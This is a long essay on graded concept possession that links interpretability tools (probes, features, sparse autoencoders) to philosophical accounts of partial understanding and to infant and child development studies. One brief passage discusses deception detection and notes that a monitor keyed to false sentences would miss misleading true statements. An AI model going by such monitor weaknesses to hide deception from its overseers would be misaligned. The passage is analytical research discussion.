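# Is Concept Possession in Neural Networks Graded, and What Does That Mean for Interpretability Claims?

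## What does it mean to say a neural network has a concept?

A concept is a component of thought that lets a thinker classify things and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a cat can tell cats from dogs and work out that the cat next door probably hunts mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and describes a long disagreement about what they are. The usual view in cognitive science is that they are mental representations, something like words inside the head. Some philosophers hold that they are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat consists in being able to pick out cats and reason about them. Others hold that they are abstract meanings, which exist whether or not anyone ever thinks them.

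A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such networks. Researchers in this field often report that a model "represents" harm or contains a "deception feature", and readers can easily take these words to mean more than the experiments support.

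Part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers and philosophers define "concept" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. This definition does not require inference. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks for more. He leaves open what concepts are but gives them two functions: they sort objects into those that fall under the concept and those that don't, and they let their owner perform certain tasks. He adds that learning a concept comes in degrees. A child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes when one of the numbers is negative. Perhaps a model can likewise have a concept, such as harm,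 only in part.

### Inside the model

Suppose a user types, "How do I get into a locked car without the key?" The user may have left the keys on the seat, or may be a thief. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds new numbers to them based on the current lists. These additions include information from earlier tokens, so the list for "key" comes to reflect the locked car as well. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's activations, and repeats the whole process to produce a reply, perhaps a locksmith's number or a refusal.

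Researchers look in these activations for features, which are units or directions that they treat as carrying one meaning. A unit is a single number in the list, often called a neuron. On the standard view, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use directions instead. A direction is a set of multipliers, one for each number in the list. Each number is multiplied by its multiplier, and the sum of the results measures how strongly the feature fires. If the list had only three numbers, activations of (2, 5, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) would give 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A researcher who finds that the total is high for requests about theft and poison, and near zero for requests about soup, may call the direction a harm feature. Barez and colleagues caution that the method assumes a concept lies along a straight direction, which is true of only some concepts.

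A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher trains it on activations from requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and it then produces a score for the locked-car request. The probe is separate from the model and does not affect its reply.

A researcher using a probe chooses the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that in one common design, researchers typically let between 32 and 150 features fire at a time. The features are initially unlabeled, so a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature fires most and writes a feature label, a short description such as "requests for help with break-ins".

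An intervention changes or removes part of the activations or weights to find out what the model's behaviour depends on. A researcher could subtract the harm feature while the model processes the locked-car request and see whether the model gives instructions instead of refusing. Or they could add the feature to a question about boiling eggs and see whether the model declines to help. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence. But even if a direction moves a model towards refusal, other parts of the model may do so too.

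### Three claims about harm

These tools can support three different claims, and people often slide from one to the next:

1. The activations contain information about harm that an observer can read.
2. The model represents harm.
3. The model has the concept of harm.

The word "representation" has a loose sense and a strict one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine-learning writers sometimes use it for any intermediate pattern of activations. In that loose sense, every model that processes a request represents something about it. In the strict sense, common in philosophy, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide what the system does. Whether a model has a representation of this kind has to be shown empirically, and a successful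 probe is not enough to show it, because activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses a paper map to show how something can carry information without representing it. A traveller's map carries information about the streets and about which ink the factory had in stock on the day of printing. The traveller uses the map to find the way, which has nothing to do with ink supplies, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Likewise, a probe might be able to separate the locked-car request from a soup recipe using the model's activations, even though nothing in the model's reply depends on the difference. For the model to represent harm, some internal state has to help cause behaviour that concerns harm, such as a refusal, a warning or a question about who owns the car.

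Even that is not enough for a concept. Shea (2024) observes in *Concepts* that English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/. Something in the listener sorts the sounds into two categories, and the sorting affects what the listener does. Yet a person can hear /r/ perfectly well without having a representation of it that they could use in deliberate thought. Suppose a model has an internal state that responds to harmful requests and triggers refusals, but does nothing else. The state plays no part when the model has to judge who would get hurt, how badly, or whether the owner's permission changes anything. Such a model represents harm much as the listener represents /r/.

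To have a concept, a model would need something it could use for many purposes and combine with whatever else it can process. Shea reports that many theorists require this free recombination. On their view, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. A model with the concept of harm that can process a dog harming a child should also be able to process a child harming a dog. Shea's own definition also ties concepts to conscious deliberation, which is much harder to test for in a model than recombination.

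### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it stands for. In the printed word "poison", the vehicle is a few marks of ink, which are not themselves toxic, and the content is a kind of substance. In a model, the vehicle might be a direction in the activations at one layer, and the content might be harm.

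Interpretability researchers confuse content and vehicle, or at least use the word "feature" for both. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, which is content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) collects other uses, in which a feature may be a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork behind some behaviour), all of which are vehicles. The double use is understandable, because finding a feature means matching something inside the model to something outside it, and researchers then use the word for either one.

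The sentence "the harm feature is stronger in this request" can mean that the request is more dangerous or that the feature's activation is higher. The word "knife" in a recipe might raise the activation without making the request more dangerous. Williams and colleagues argue that this distinction also separates research into what content models represent from research into which internal states carry that content.

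A researcher can identify the right vehicle but misjudge its content. Suppose an intervention shows beyond doubt that a certain direction controls whether the model refuses the locked-car request. The model uses that vehicle, but its content may be narrower than harm, such as "requests that resemble the ones developers trained the model to refuse". It is clearer to use "feature" for the internal direction or unit and treat the label as a hypothesis about its content.

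### Four things that come in degrees

Talk of a model having a concept "to some degree" can refer to at least four different quantities.

Typicality is how good an example of its category something is. Margolis and Laurence report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. But a plum is still entirely a fruit, and if someone takes slightly longer to agree that it is one, that doesn't mean they lack part of the concept. Harms also vary in typicality. For example, poisoning someone is a more typical harm than spreading an embarrassing photograph.

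Confidence is how sure the thinker is that the concept applies. A speaker in Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy?* imagines a five-year-old who announces that her daddy is a doctor. She may have no doubt about it, but she understands little of what she is saying, because she does not know what separates a doctor from a quack or that doctors need a licence. Confidence and understanding both come in degrees, and they vary separately. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had models predict whether they would refuse a request and rate how sure they were. For well-calibrated models, keeping only the more confident predictions left 85% of the cases, and 98.3% of those predictions were correct. These figures measure how well models forecast their own refusals, and a model could score just as well with a very crude idea of what makes a request harmful.

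Feature strength is the total from the multiply-and-add calculation, which measures how strongly the feature fires on a given input. Researchers also measure strength across many inputs, as the share of the variation in a model's activations that a feature accounts for. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes that share from the feature's computational role, meaning what it contributes to the output. It reports that a feature's complexity and the order in which the network learned it both bias how the network represents it, so a large share may reflect the history of training as much as the feature's role.

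Mastery of a concept is how fully and correctly a person understands it. For a model, it is how much of the concept's role the model can carry out. A child who can add only positive numbers has partial mastery of addition.

An invented case illustrates how far mastery can lag behind the rest. Model A has learned to refuse requests that mention poison, and someone asks it, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" Someone else asks Model B, which has had much broader training, whether to post a picture of a friend asleep on the bus.

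| Quantity | Model A, the dog | Model B, the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality of the case | High | Low |
| Confidence that the request is harmful | 99% | 60% |
| Strength of the harm feature | Near its maximum | Barely above zero |
| Further tests of harm passed | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The further tests cover other abilities that depend on the concept of harm. Model A cannot name who would suffer if the dog died. It helps a user who wants something to put in the dog's food "so it never barks again", because the request doesn't include the word "poison". It explains where to hide a grandfather's heart pills. It refuses to help a vet who needs to know which poisons to test for, and it denies that an antidote would help. Model B handles all five, though it hesitates over the photograph, as many people would.

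Only mastery is relevant to whether a model partly has a concept. Mastery can be seen only across many requests of different kinds, whereas typicality, confidence and the strength of a feature's response can each be high on a single request. A score of three out of five tests would still be a crude measure of mastery, because someone has to decide which tests to include and how much each should count.

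Counting abilities in this way assumes that a concept consists at least partly of abilities. The philosopher McGinn rejects this assumption in *Fodor on Concept Possession*. He takes a concept to be a mental representation, which a thinker either has or lacks, and argues that people can get better at thinking but not at possessing concepts. On his view, the five tests measure a thinker's abilities related to harm, and possession is a separate matter. The tests are just as informative if he is right, because Model A will still help with the dog's food.

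### Harm and deception

Williams and colleagues describe detecting deception as one of the main hopes for interpretability, since a deceptive model's behaviour might not reveal the deception. But deception is a demanding concept. The standard philosophical account they cite defines it as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. A football feint or the omission of a crucial fact can therefore deceive without any false statement, while jokes, novels and honest mistakes can contain falsehoods without being deceptive. An internal state that responded only to false sentences would capture only part of the concept, so a monitor built on it would flag fiction and miss statements that were true but chosen to mislead.

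The abilities associated with the concept of harm can also be separated. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had lost much of their capacity to produce harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks.

How much of this matters depends on what the claim is used for. A developer who wants an early warning about familiar kinds of request may need only readable information. Barez and colleagues consider early detection a proper use of probes, but they consider judging a model's safety from probe results an improper one. A developer who says that a model understands harm is predicting how it will handle untested requests, and whether that prediction holds depends on how much of the concept's role the model has mastered.

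## Can someone have a concept they only partly understand?

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. The man knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, that there are several kinds, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. Then he develops a pain in his thigh and tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

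Burge says that the man was already thinking about arthritis before the doctor corrected him. The man had misunderstood what arthritis is, so he had a false belief about it. If he had instead been using the word for a wider complaint that can affect thighs as well as joints, as someone might object, his fear could have been correct. He would then have had no reason to accept the doctor's correction and could have replied that they meant different things.

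Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. Until he visits the doctor, his body, his aches and every word he hears and speaks are the same as before. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed patients use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh. Philosophers often call this wider group "tharthritis". The man's word doesn't mean arthritis here, and since he has no other word for it, Burge thinks he probably has no thoughts about arthritis. He has the possibly true belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh.

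The man is the same inside in both cases, yet he thinks different things. Burge concludes that what people think depends partly on the community around them, a view he calls anti-individualism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers commonly rejected this view at first, but few did by the early 21st century. But accepting the view doesn't settle whether people can think with concepts they only partly understand. Sorgiovanni defends an argument for its social version that doesn't assume they can.

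### Deference

The patient lets the doctor correct him. Philosophers call this deference, and many think it explains how he can think about arthritis without knowing exactly what it is, because he uses the word on the understanding that experts know. Segal attributes to Burge the view that anyone minimally competent with a public word can use it with its public meaning. If so, the patient and a rheumatologist mean the same thing when each says "Mr Jones has arthritis", though only the rheumatologist believes that arthritis is by definition a condition of the joints.

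Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, calls deference "a red herring". He collects cases in which people seem to think with concepts they have not mastered, without deferring to anyone. Before most judges had met economic theory, a judge might have reasoned that someone should take a precaution when its expected utility exceeded its cost, without knowing that anyone else used such a concept. A woman who learned a difficult concept at school may forget half of it without noticing. Isaac Newton thought about mathematical limits when he developed calculus, but his attempts to explain them were confused, and nobody else fully grasped the concept either.

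Newton's case is the hardest to explain by deference, but whether he only partly understood limits is open to dispute. As Verdejo explains in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (2018), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke credits Newton with an "implicit conception" of a limit. Newton could reason well about limits, and he could have followed the definition that Karl Weierstrass gave more than a century later and seen that it was right. He arguably understood limits fully and lacked only the words to define them.

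To explain all these cases, Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, proposes that a belief involves a concept when the believer is answerable to the concept's standards, whether or not they can meet them. The patient is answerable to a standard that confines arthritis to the joints, which is why the doctor can tell him he is wrong. Deference is one way of becoming answerable, and there may be others. This account fits the patient well, but it is less clear what made Newton answerable to a standard that nobody had yet stated.

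Burge thinks that people's physical surroundings, as well as other people, affect which concepts they have. In *Other Bodies* he considers Adam, who knows no chemistry, and Adam's double on a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. Burge argues that when Adam hopes there is water within twenty miles, his double hopes for something else, although neither man knows what his liquid is made of. He attributes the difference mainly to their physical surroundings, with their communities playing a mediating part.

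### Two senses of "having a concept"

The philosopher Kent Bach has "no idea" what it would be to think with a concept one incompletely understands, because he can't see what understanding a concept adds to possessing it (quoted in Abath 2020, *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*).

The question is hard partly because "having a concept" has a weak sense and a strong one. Greenberg notes that it can mean being able to have thoughts that involve the concept, or having mastered it. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, draws much the same line between possessing a concept "nominally", which means having beliefs, desires or other attitudes that involve it, and possessing it "determinately", which also requires understanding it. The patient has the concept of arthritis in the weak sense, since he fears that he has arthritis in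 his thigh, but he lacks it in the strong sense. People who say he has the concept may therefore agree on everything about him with people who say he doesn't. They disagree in substance only if one of them thinks that nobody can have a concept in the weak sense without having it in the strong one.

### Why Peacocke's theory seems to require mastery

Peacocke's theory leads towards that stronger claim. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he argues that a concept's possession condition, a statement of what it takes to have the concept, determines which concept it is. For example, to have the concept expressed by "and", a thinker must find it compelling to infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and to infer each part from the combined thought. Someone willing to conclude "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" alone would be using "and" to express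 a different concept.

Peacocke bases this on what he calls the Principle of Dependence. Under this principle, a correct account of how someone who has mastered a concept is able to think with it covers everything about the concept's nature.

Verdejo explains why requiring someone to have "mastered" a concept leads to a demand for full understanding. A possession condition specifies what someone has to understand to have a concept, and it has to pick out that concept and no other. Partial understanding wouldn't pick it out, because other concepts may share the part that is understood, so the condition has to require full understanding. Peacocke requires the thinker to know, perhaps only tacitly, what it takes for something to be a case of arthritis, which the patient doesn't know. Full understanding needn't include knowing everything about arthritis or being able to define it.

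Peacocke saw the difficulty and answered that a report such as "he believes he has arthritis in his thigh" can be true of someone who doesn't meet the possession condition. Abath quotes the conditions Peacocke considered sufficient for such reports involving "red": the speaker sincerely asserts sentences containing the word, knows roughly what kind of word it is (that it names a colour), and defers to other speakers about its use. The patient easily meets the equivalent conditions for "arthritis". Verdejo objects that if the report is true, the patient must be thinking of his disease in some way, and it is hard to say what way that is if he isn't using the concept of arthritis. Verdejo adds that Peacocke's later work seems to allow that people can possess concepts they only partly grasp.

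Requiring full mastery would also imply that people lack many concepts they seem to have. For example, many people don't know that sponges are animals, yet they seem to have the concept of an animal. For natural kinds, Peacocke requires only that a thinker accept that something belongs to the kind if it is of the same underlying sort as the examples they have met. But Verdejo points out that a biology student who has just seen a few pictures of frogs, and heard that they are amphibians, would immediately meet this condition while still knowing almost nothing about what makes something an amphibian.

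Experts make conceptual mistakes too. John Dalton, the founder of atomic theory, believed that atoms were indivisible. If that mistake meant he lacked the concept of an atom, physicists who say he was wrong about atoms would not really be disagreeing with him.

Giving each person a private concept that they understand perfectly doesn't help either. Verdejo imagines Sally, who uses "animal" just as zoologists do except that she leaves out sponges. We could credit her with the concept "tanimal", which excludes sponges, and then she would never be wrong about it. But she would share that concept with hardly anyone, and the same would be true of everyone else with a slightly odd understanding of something.

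### The dilemma

Verdejo (2014), in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession*, a paper with Xavier de Donato, turns the problem into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that possession conditions individuate concepts. Applied to arthritis, it goes like this:

1. The possession condition for arthritis has to settle who has the concept, and it has to distinguish that concept from every other.
2. Either the condition covers people like the patient, who only partly understand the concept, or it doesn't.
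3. Suppose it covers them. Then it must be weak enough for the patient to meet. But nothing in his understanding separates arthritis from tharthritis, so a condition that he meets won't separate them either, and it fails to individuate the concept.
4. Suppose it doesn't cover them. Then it may well separate arthritis from tharthritis, but it applies only to people who have mastered the concept. A theory built on such conditions leaves out too many people to be a general account of what it is to have a concept.

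By 2018 Verdejo had concluded that a theory of concept possession should cover people like the patient. He still treats possession as all-or-nothing. On his view, a person either can or can't think about arthritis as such, but those who can may differ in how well they have mastered the concept.

The theorist must then explain what determines which concept a person has when they only partly understand it. Verdejo calls this the determination challenge. Requiring enough knowledge instead of full knowledge can still leave the concept undetermined. Suppose that, to have the concept of a sofa, it is enough to know that sofas are for sitting on and have an upholstered back and seat. Armchairs and divans also fit that description, so this knowledge doesn't determine which concept the person has.

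It is also unclear how much error is compatible with having a concept. A rational man might regularly call a chair a sofa, in good light and with all the relevant facts available. If possession required full mastery, his mistake would show that he lacked the concept of a sofa or was using a different one. If partial mastery is enough, he may have the concept and misapply it, so we need another way to tell whether he has it. Verdejo thinks theorists may find one, perhaps by linking a person's understanding to a particular subject matter even where the understanding is poor, but he leaves open whether this can work.

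### Evans's Generality Constraint

One possible minimum standard is that concepts can be freely recombined, which many theorists require and which doesn't depend on accuracy. Under the Generality Constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans stated in 1982, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. If the patient can think that his father is bald and that his neighbour has arthritis, he must also be able to think that his father has arthritis. Someone who could think only of the neighbour as having arthritis would not be using "has arthritis" as a separate part of the thought.

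The patient passes easily, because his mistake required him to take a concept he had learned in connection with wrists and ankles and apply it to his thigh. The five-year-old who says that Daddy is a doctor may do worse. "Doctor" is a separable part of her thought if she can wonder whether Mummy or her teacher is a doctor too, but not if the sentence is just something she has learned to say about Daddy.

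Taken literally, the constraint can't be met in part, because a single missing combination breaks it. But we could count combinations. Someone with ideas of ten individuals and ten properties should be able to form a hundred simple thoughts, and a child might manage sixty of them. We could reasonably say that she partly meets the constraint, provided that the forty failures come from her concepts and not from tiredness or a short memory. For example, she might be able to think of any grown-up as a doctor but not of another child growing up to be one.

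Even a perfect score would not show that she understood the concept, because a person could combine "arthritis" with every part of the body and be wrong about most of them.

### How people fall short of mastery

Bealer distinguishes errors in understanding a concept from gaps. Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, has made an error. Another of Burge's characters has a gap, because he doesn't know whether contracts have to be in writing. In Bealer's terms, both men possess their concepts nominally but not determinately, meaning they have beliefs involving the concepts but don't fully understand them.

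Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, explains determinate possession in terms of what a thinker could work out by reflection if they had as much intelligence, attention and memory as they needed, and any further concepts required to frame the question, while still understanding the original concept in the same way. He sets two main requirements. Roughly, correctness requires that whatever the thinker could stably settle on by reflection is true, and completeness requires that the thinker could reach the truth about what the concept applies to. A misunderstanding like the patient's fails on correctness, because greater intelligence alone would not stop him from thinking that arthritis can occur in thighs. Incomplete understanding fails on completeness, because the man with the contract would still have no answer after reflecting.

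Critics objected that this is too demanding, since nobody has intuitions about how a concept relates to every other concept. Bealer replied that they had misread him, and that a thinker needs to be able to settle a question only if they already understand everything in it.

A thinker either meets Bealer's standard or doesn't, but Abath makes having a concept a matter of degree. He starts from the idea that having the concept of arthritis means knowing what arthritis is. Knowing *that* something is so does not seem to come in degrees, since it is odd to say that Alice knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. But if Peter can name most of the guests at a party, he knows for the most part who came. Abath argues that people can likewise know in part what something is. Peter's answer is only incomplete, though, whereas the arthritis patient has several right answers to "What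 is arthritis?" and one wrong one.

This account makes partial possession less mysterious because it builds degrees out of all-or-nothing knowledge, such as Peter's knowing that Anna came to the party. But it ranks people badly. Abath says that people who have only true beliefs about arthritis know what it is to a greater degree than people who also have false ones. A teenager who knows only that arthritis makes joints hurt would then outrank a rheumatologist who is mistaken about the cause of one rare form. Some errors have to count for more than others, and some shouldn't count at all. Verdejo, for example, counts an error as conceptual only if it results from neither irrationality nor a lack of specific empirical information.

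The speaker in Big Think who gives the "Daddy is a doctor" example goes further than Abath and concludes that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does. On this view, the girl sort of believes her father is a doctor. She may only sort of know what a daddy is, and perhaps no adult ever believes anything "full bore" either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view of categories in general. *Hold Your Definition*, a blog post about one of his books, quotes his advice to "quell our desire to draw lines".

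### Three positions on the patient

These arguments leave three main positions on partial understanding, and each gives a different account of the visit to the doctor.

| Position | Did the patient have the concept of arthritis? | What did he believe about his thigh? | What did the doctor's correction change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession requires full mastery | No | Something, but not that he had arthritis there | Whether he had the concept |
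| Possession has a low threshold, and mastery comes in degrees | Yes | That he had arthritis there, which was false | How well he understood the concept |
| Possession itself comes in degrees | In part | He sort of believed that he had arthritis there | How far he had the concept |

The position that requires full mastery gives the strangest account of the case. The patient has been thinking about his aching wrists for years, but on this view none of those thoughts involved the concept of arthritis, which he acquired only when he heard one sentence from the doctor. Under Peacocke's separate conditions for reports, it is true to say that the patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh, but those conditions don't identify a concept he could have used to believe it.

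Greenberg describes weaker versions of the requirement, which a person can meet by deferring to someone who has mastered the concept, or to a group whose members have collectively mastered it. The patient meets these versions, but Newton doesn't unless his implicit grasp of limits counts as mastery.

The other two positions are much closer together. Whether we say "he has the concept but doesn't fully understand it" or "he has most of the concept", we expect him to reason sensibly about his wrists and go wrong about his thigh. In some cases the two positions differ only in wording. If someone has overheard the word "arthritis" once and knows only that it is an illness, we expect the same behavior from him however we describe his understanding. A philosopher who believes in a threshold has to say whether he knows enough to have the concept, and the determination challenge shows how hard that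 is to decide. A philosopher who believes in degrees can say that he "barely" has it, but still has to explain how much each piece of understanding counts.

The difference is more than verbal because it affects which concept we say the patient has. His use of the word fits tharthritis perfectly, since tharthritis can occur in thighs, but fits arthritis only partly. If the degree to which someone has a concept depended only on how well their abilities fit it, he would fully have the concept of tharthritis, which nobody around him has ever heard of, and only partly have the concept of arthritis, so the doctor would be wrong to correct him.

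To avoid this result, a defender of degrees has to say that something besides fit makes arthritis the concept the patient partly has, perhaps his deference, his community's use of the word, or the standard he is answerable to. But defenders of a low threshold can already use these to explain how he has the concept at all, without saying that possession comes in degrees. Deference may come in degrees too, since a patient might accept a correction from a rheumatologist but not from a relative. Even so, a patient who accepts the correction reluctantly was still simply wrong about arthritis.

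A person's abilities therefore show how well they understand a concept only once we know which concept it is. Burge's two men would give the same answers to any questions about their aches until the doctor replies. Yet one misunderstands arthritis while the other understands tharthritis, and we would have to look at how the people around them use the word to find out which is which.

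## What does partial possession look like in children?

When a three-year-old learns the word "four", it is clear which concept she is learning, because everyone around her uses the word for the same number. Psychologists can therefore ask how much of the concept she has, which makes her easier to study than Burge's two men. They often find dissociations, in which a child passes one test of a concept and fails another. Two well-studied examples are babies' understanding of hidden objects and preschoolers' understanding of number words.

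### Looking and reaching

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when we can't perceive them. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested it by hiding a toy while a baby watched, and babies don't retrieve the toy until they are about eight months old. Later researchers measured how long babies look at things, and found that from about 3.5 months they look longer when something impossible seems to happen to a hidden object, such as another object passing straight through it. This suggests that they expect the hidden object to still be there more than four months before they will retrieve it.

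One common explanation was that young babies know where the toy is but can't yet do one thing to achieve another, such as lifting a cloth to get what is underneath. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested this by first teaching 7-month-olds the action they would need.

In their first experiment, a toy sat out of reach on the far end of a towel. Parents showed their babies how to pull the towel, guided their hands and cheered them on, until each baby had fetched the toy unaided twice in a row. Then the experimenter placed a clear or opaque screen between the baby and the far end of the towel, with a toy behind it on only half the trials. Babies may pull a towel just for fun, so the researchers measured how much more often they pulled it when there was a toy to get.

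The babies used the towel to get the toy much more often when they could see it. But they may have taken the opaque screen for a wall that the toy couldn't pass through, or needed to watch the toy coming closer to keep pulling. So in a second experiment, pushing a button made the toy slide under the screen and straight down to the baby. Training with visible toys might still have taught the babies to act only on visible toys, so babies in a third experiment learned to push the button with no toy present and had equal experience of both screens.

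Each experiment tested 12 babies, who had seven trials of each kind. The table gives the average number of times they pulled the towel or pushed the button.

| Experiment | Clear screen, toy | Clear screen, no toy | Opaque screen, toy | Opaque screen, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Button | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Button, trained without toys | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

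In the third experiment, babies behind the opaque screen pushed the button on about half the trials, so they were willing to act. But they pushed it equally often whether or not there was a toy, even though they had seen the toy or the empty ledge only about two seconds earlier.

The samples were small, and the first two results were only just statistically significant, on one-sided tests. Another 28 babies never learned the action well enough to take part. One of them wouldn't pull the towel for a toy during training but soon afterwards pulled it easily to get her bottle, so her failure in training didn't show that she couldn't do it.

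The design is still a good way to tell whether a failure comes from the task or from what the child knows. The action was the same with both screens, but only the opaque one required the baby to keep an unseen toy in mind. Babies did worse with the opaque screen, so difficulty with the action can't be the whole explanation. The comparison rules out only the demands it holds constant, though, and Munakata and colleagues accept that someone could still attribute the difference to memory or attention.

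### One representation that grows stronger

Their own explanation is that babies' representations of hidden objects start weak and strengthen with experience. A weak representation may be enough to make a baby look longer at something unexpected but not enough to make her reach for a hidden object. They built a small neural network to show how this could work.

At each step, the network receives the position of a ball, a barrier or both, and has to predict the next input. The barrier slides in front of the ball, stays there for a while and slides back. While the ball is hidden, the input contains only the barrier, so the network can predict the ball's return only if its 15 internal units keep some trace of the ball. They can do this because they receive their own activations from the previous step along with the current input.

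Training changes the network's connections slightly each time a prediction is wrong. At first the trace of the hidden ball fades quickly. With more training it lasts longer and becomes more like the pattern the network produces for a visible ball. The researchers measured how much more strongly the network predicted a ball when there had been one than when there hadn't. This difference grew gradually, and sooner for short disappearances than for long ones.

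The researchers then gave the same internal units a second output to stand in for reaching. It had the same task as the first, but its training began later and its connections changed at a tenth of the speed. Partway through training, the network matched the 7-month-olds. Its first output distinguished a barrier with a ball behind it from one with nothing behind it. The second output responded correctly to visible balls but could barely tell the two barriers apart.

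The researchers also ran an experiment on the network that would be impossible with a baby. When the second output was just beginning to respond to hidden balls, they froze its connections and let only the internal representation keep developing. The second output improved about as much as in a normal network. When they instead froze the representation and let the output's connections develop, the output improved less and still did badly when the ball was hidden for a long time. A stronger representation can therefore be enough to turn failure into success, even if the "reaching" system does not change.

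The simulation shows that a single representation that grows stronger could produce the gap between looking and reaching. It doesn't show that this happens in babies, because the researchers built the delay into the second output and didn't simulate reaching itself. They say that looking and reaching may instead depend on separate representations, one of which develops sooner, and that they couldn't tell from the data which account is right. The two accounts imply different kinds of partial possession. On the first, the baby has one representation that is too weak for some purposes, and on the second, she has a representation that works for looking but lacks a similar one for reaching.

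It is also easy to overestimate what the network knows. After training on 30 objects, a version of it could keep track of five new ones. But as the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out, it failed when the barrier came from the other side or the ball was somewhere else. Munakata and colleagues attribute this to its narrow training. They also compare their network, and babies, to planets, which follow Kepler's laws without representing them. A system can behave as if it knew that objects persist, at least in familiar scenes, without containing an explicit statement of that principle.

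### Do babies have to learn it?

Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, defends the possibility that some knowledge develops without being shaped by experience of the things it is about. She accepts that clumsiness doesn't explain why babies fail to search for hidden objects, but she doubts that they have to learn to represent those objects.

She bases her alternative on a later experiment by Munakata with 6-month-olds. A moving object disappeared briefly on its way towards the baby because it went behind a screen, the lights went out, or both. Babies reached more when there was a screen and darkness than when there was only a screen, which is surprising because the darkness left them even less to see. Munakata's explanation was that a visible screen competes for attention with the weaker representation of the object behind it, and darkness removes the competition.

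Spelke suggests that people may be able to represent hidden objects at every age, but always more weakly than visible ones. Older children might search more successfully because they have become better at attending to what they can't see. She adds that psychologists are too quick to infer learning from a change in behaviour. The ability might have been there all along, or it might have matured without being learned. Newborn chicks solve some hidden-object problems that 8-month-old babies fail, so at least in chicks, success doesn't require months of practice.

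If representations strengthen with experience, babies should search more for hidden objects they know well. Shinskey and Munakata tested this prediction on 24 seven-month-olds in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*. They repeatedly gave each baby one clay object, usually until the baby lost interest. Then they offered that object or a new one, either in the light or in complete darkness after the baby had seen where it was.

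In the light, babies reached for new objects on 88% of trials and for the familiar one on 39%. In the dark, they reached more often for the familiar object, on 32% of trials compared with 20% for new ones. Thirteen babies searched more for the familiar object and three for new ones. The babies had no cover to lift and no visible screen to distract them, so neither can explain the difference.

The experiment shows that experience with an object makes babies more likely to search for it. But as Shinskey and Munakata point out, someone who thinks babies have the concept from the start can say that they just remember familiar objects better. Forgetting an unfamiliar toy is different from not knowing that toys continue to exist when hidden. Spelke and Munakata agree that babies represent hidden objects less strongly than visible ones. They disagree about whether that weakness limits babies' knowledge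 or their use of it, and search rates alone can't settle this.

### Give me three

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but hand over a random handful when asked for three sweets. Psychologists test this with the Give-N task, in which an experimenter asks the child for a certain number of objects from a pile, usually of 15. Children learn the first few number words slowly and in order. A "one-knower" gives one when asked for one and an unpredictable larger number when asked for any other number. Several months later she becomes a two-knower, and then a three-knower.

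The traditional account is that after learning "three" or "four", children realise that the last word of a correct count gives the number of things in the set. This is called the cardinal principle, and grasping it suddenly lets them use all the number words they can recite. The psychologist Karen Wynn found that children typically reach this point at about three and a half, around a year after learning "one" (reported in Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006, *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*).

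Suppose a girl gives three bananas when asked for three, but also when asked for four. The usual scoring classes her as a two-knower, because credit for "three" requires giving three only when asked for three. This puts her in the same category as a boy who grabs a handful for either number.

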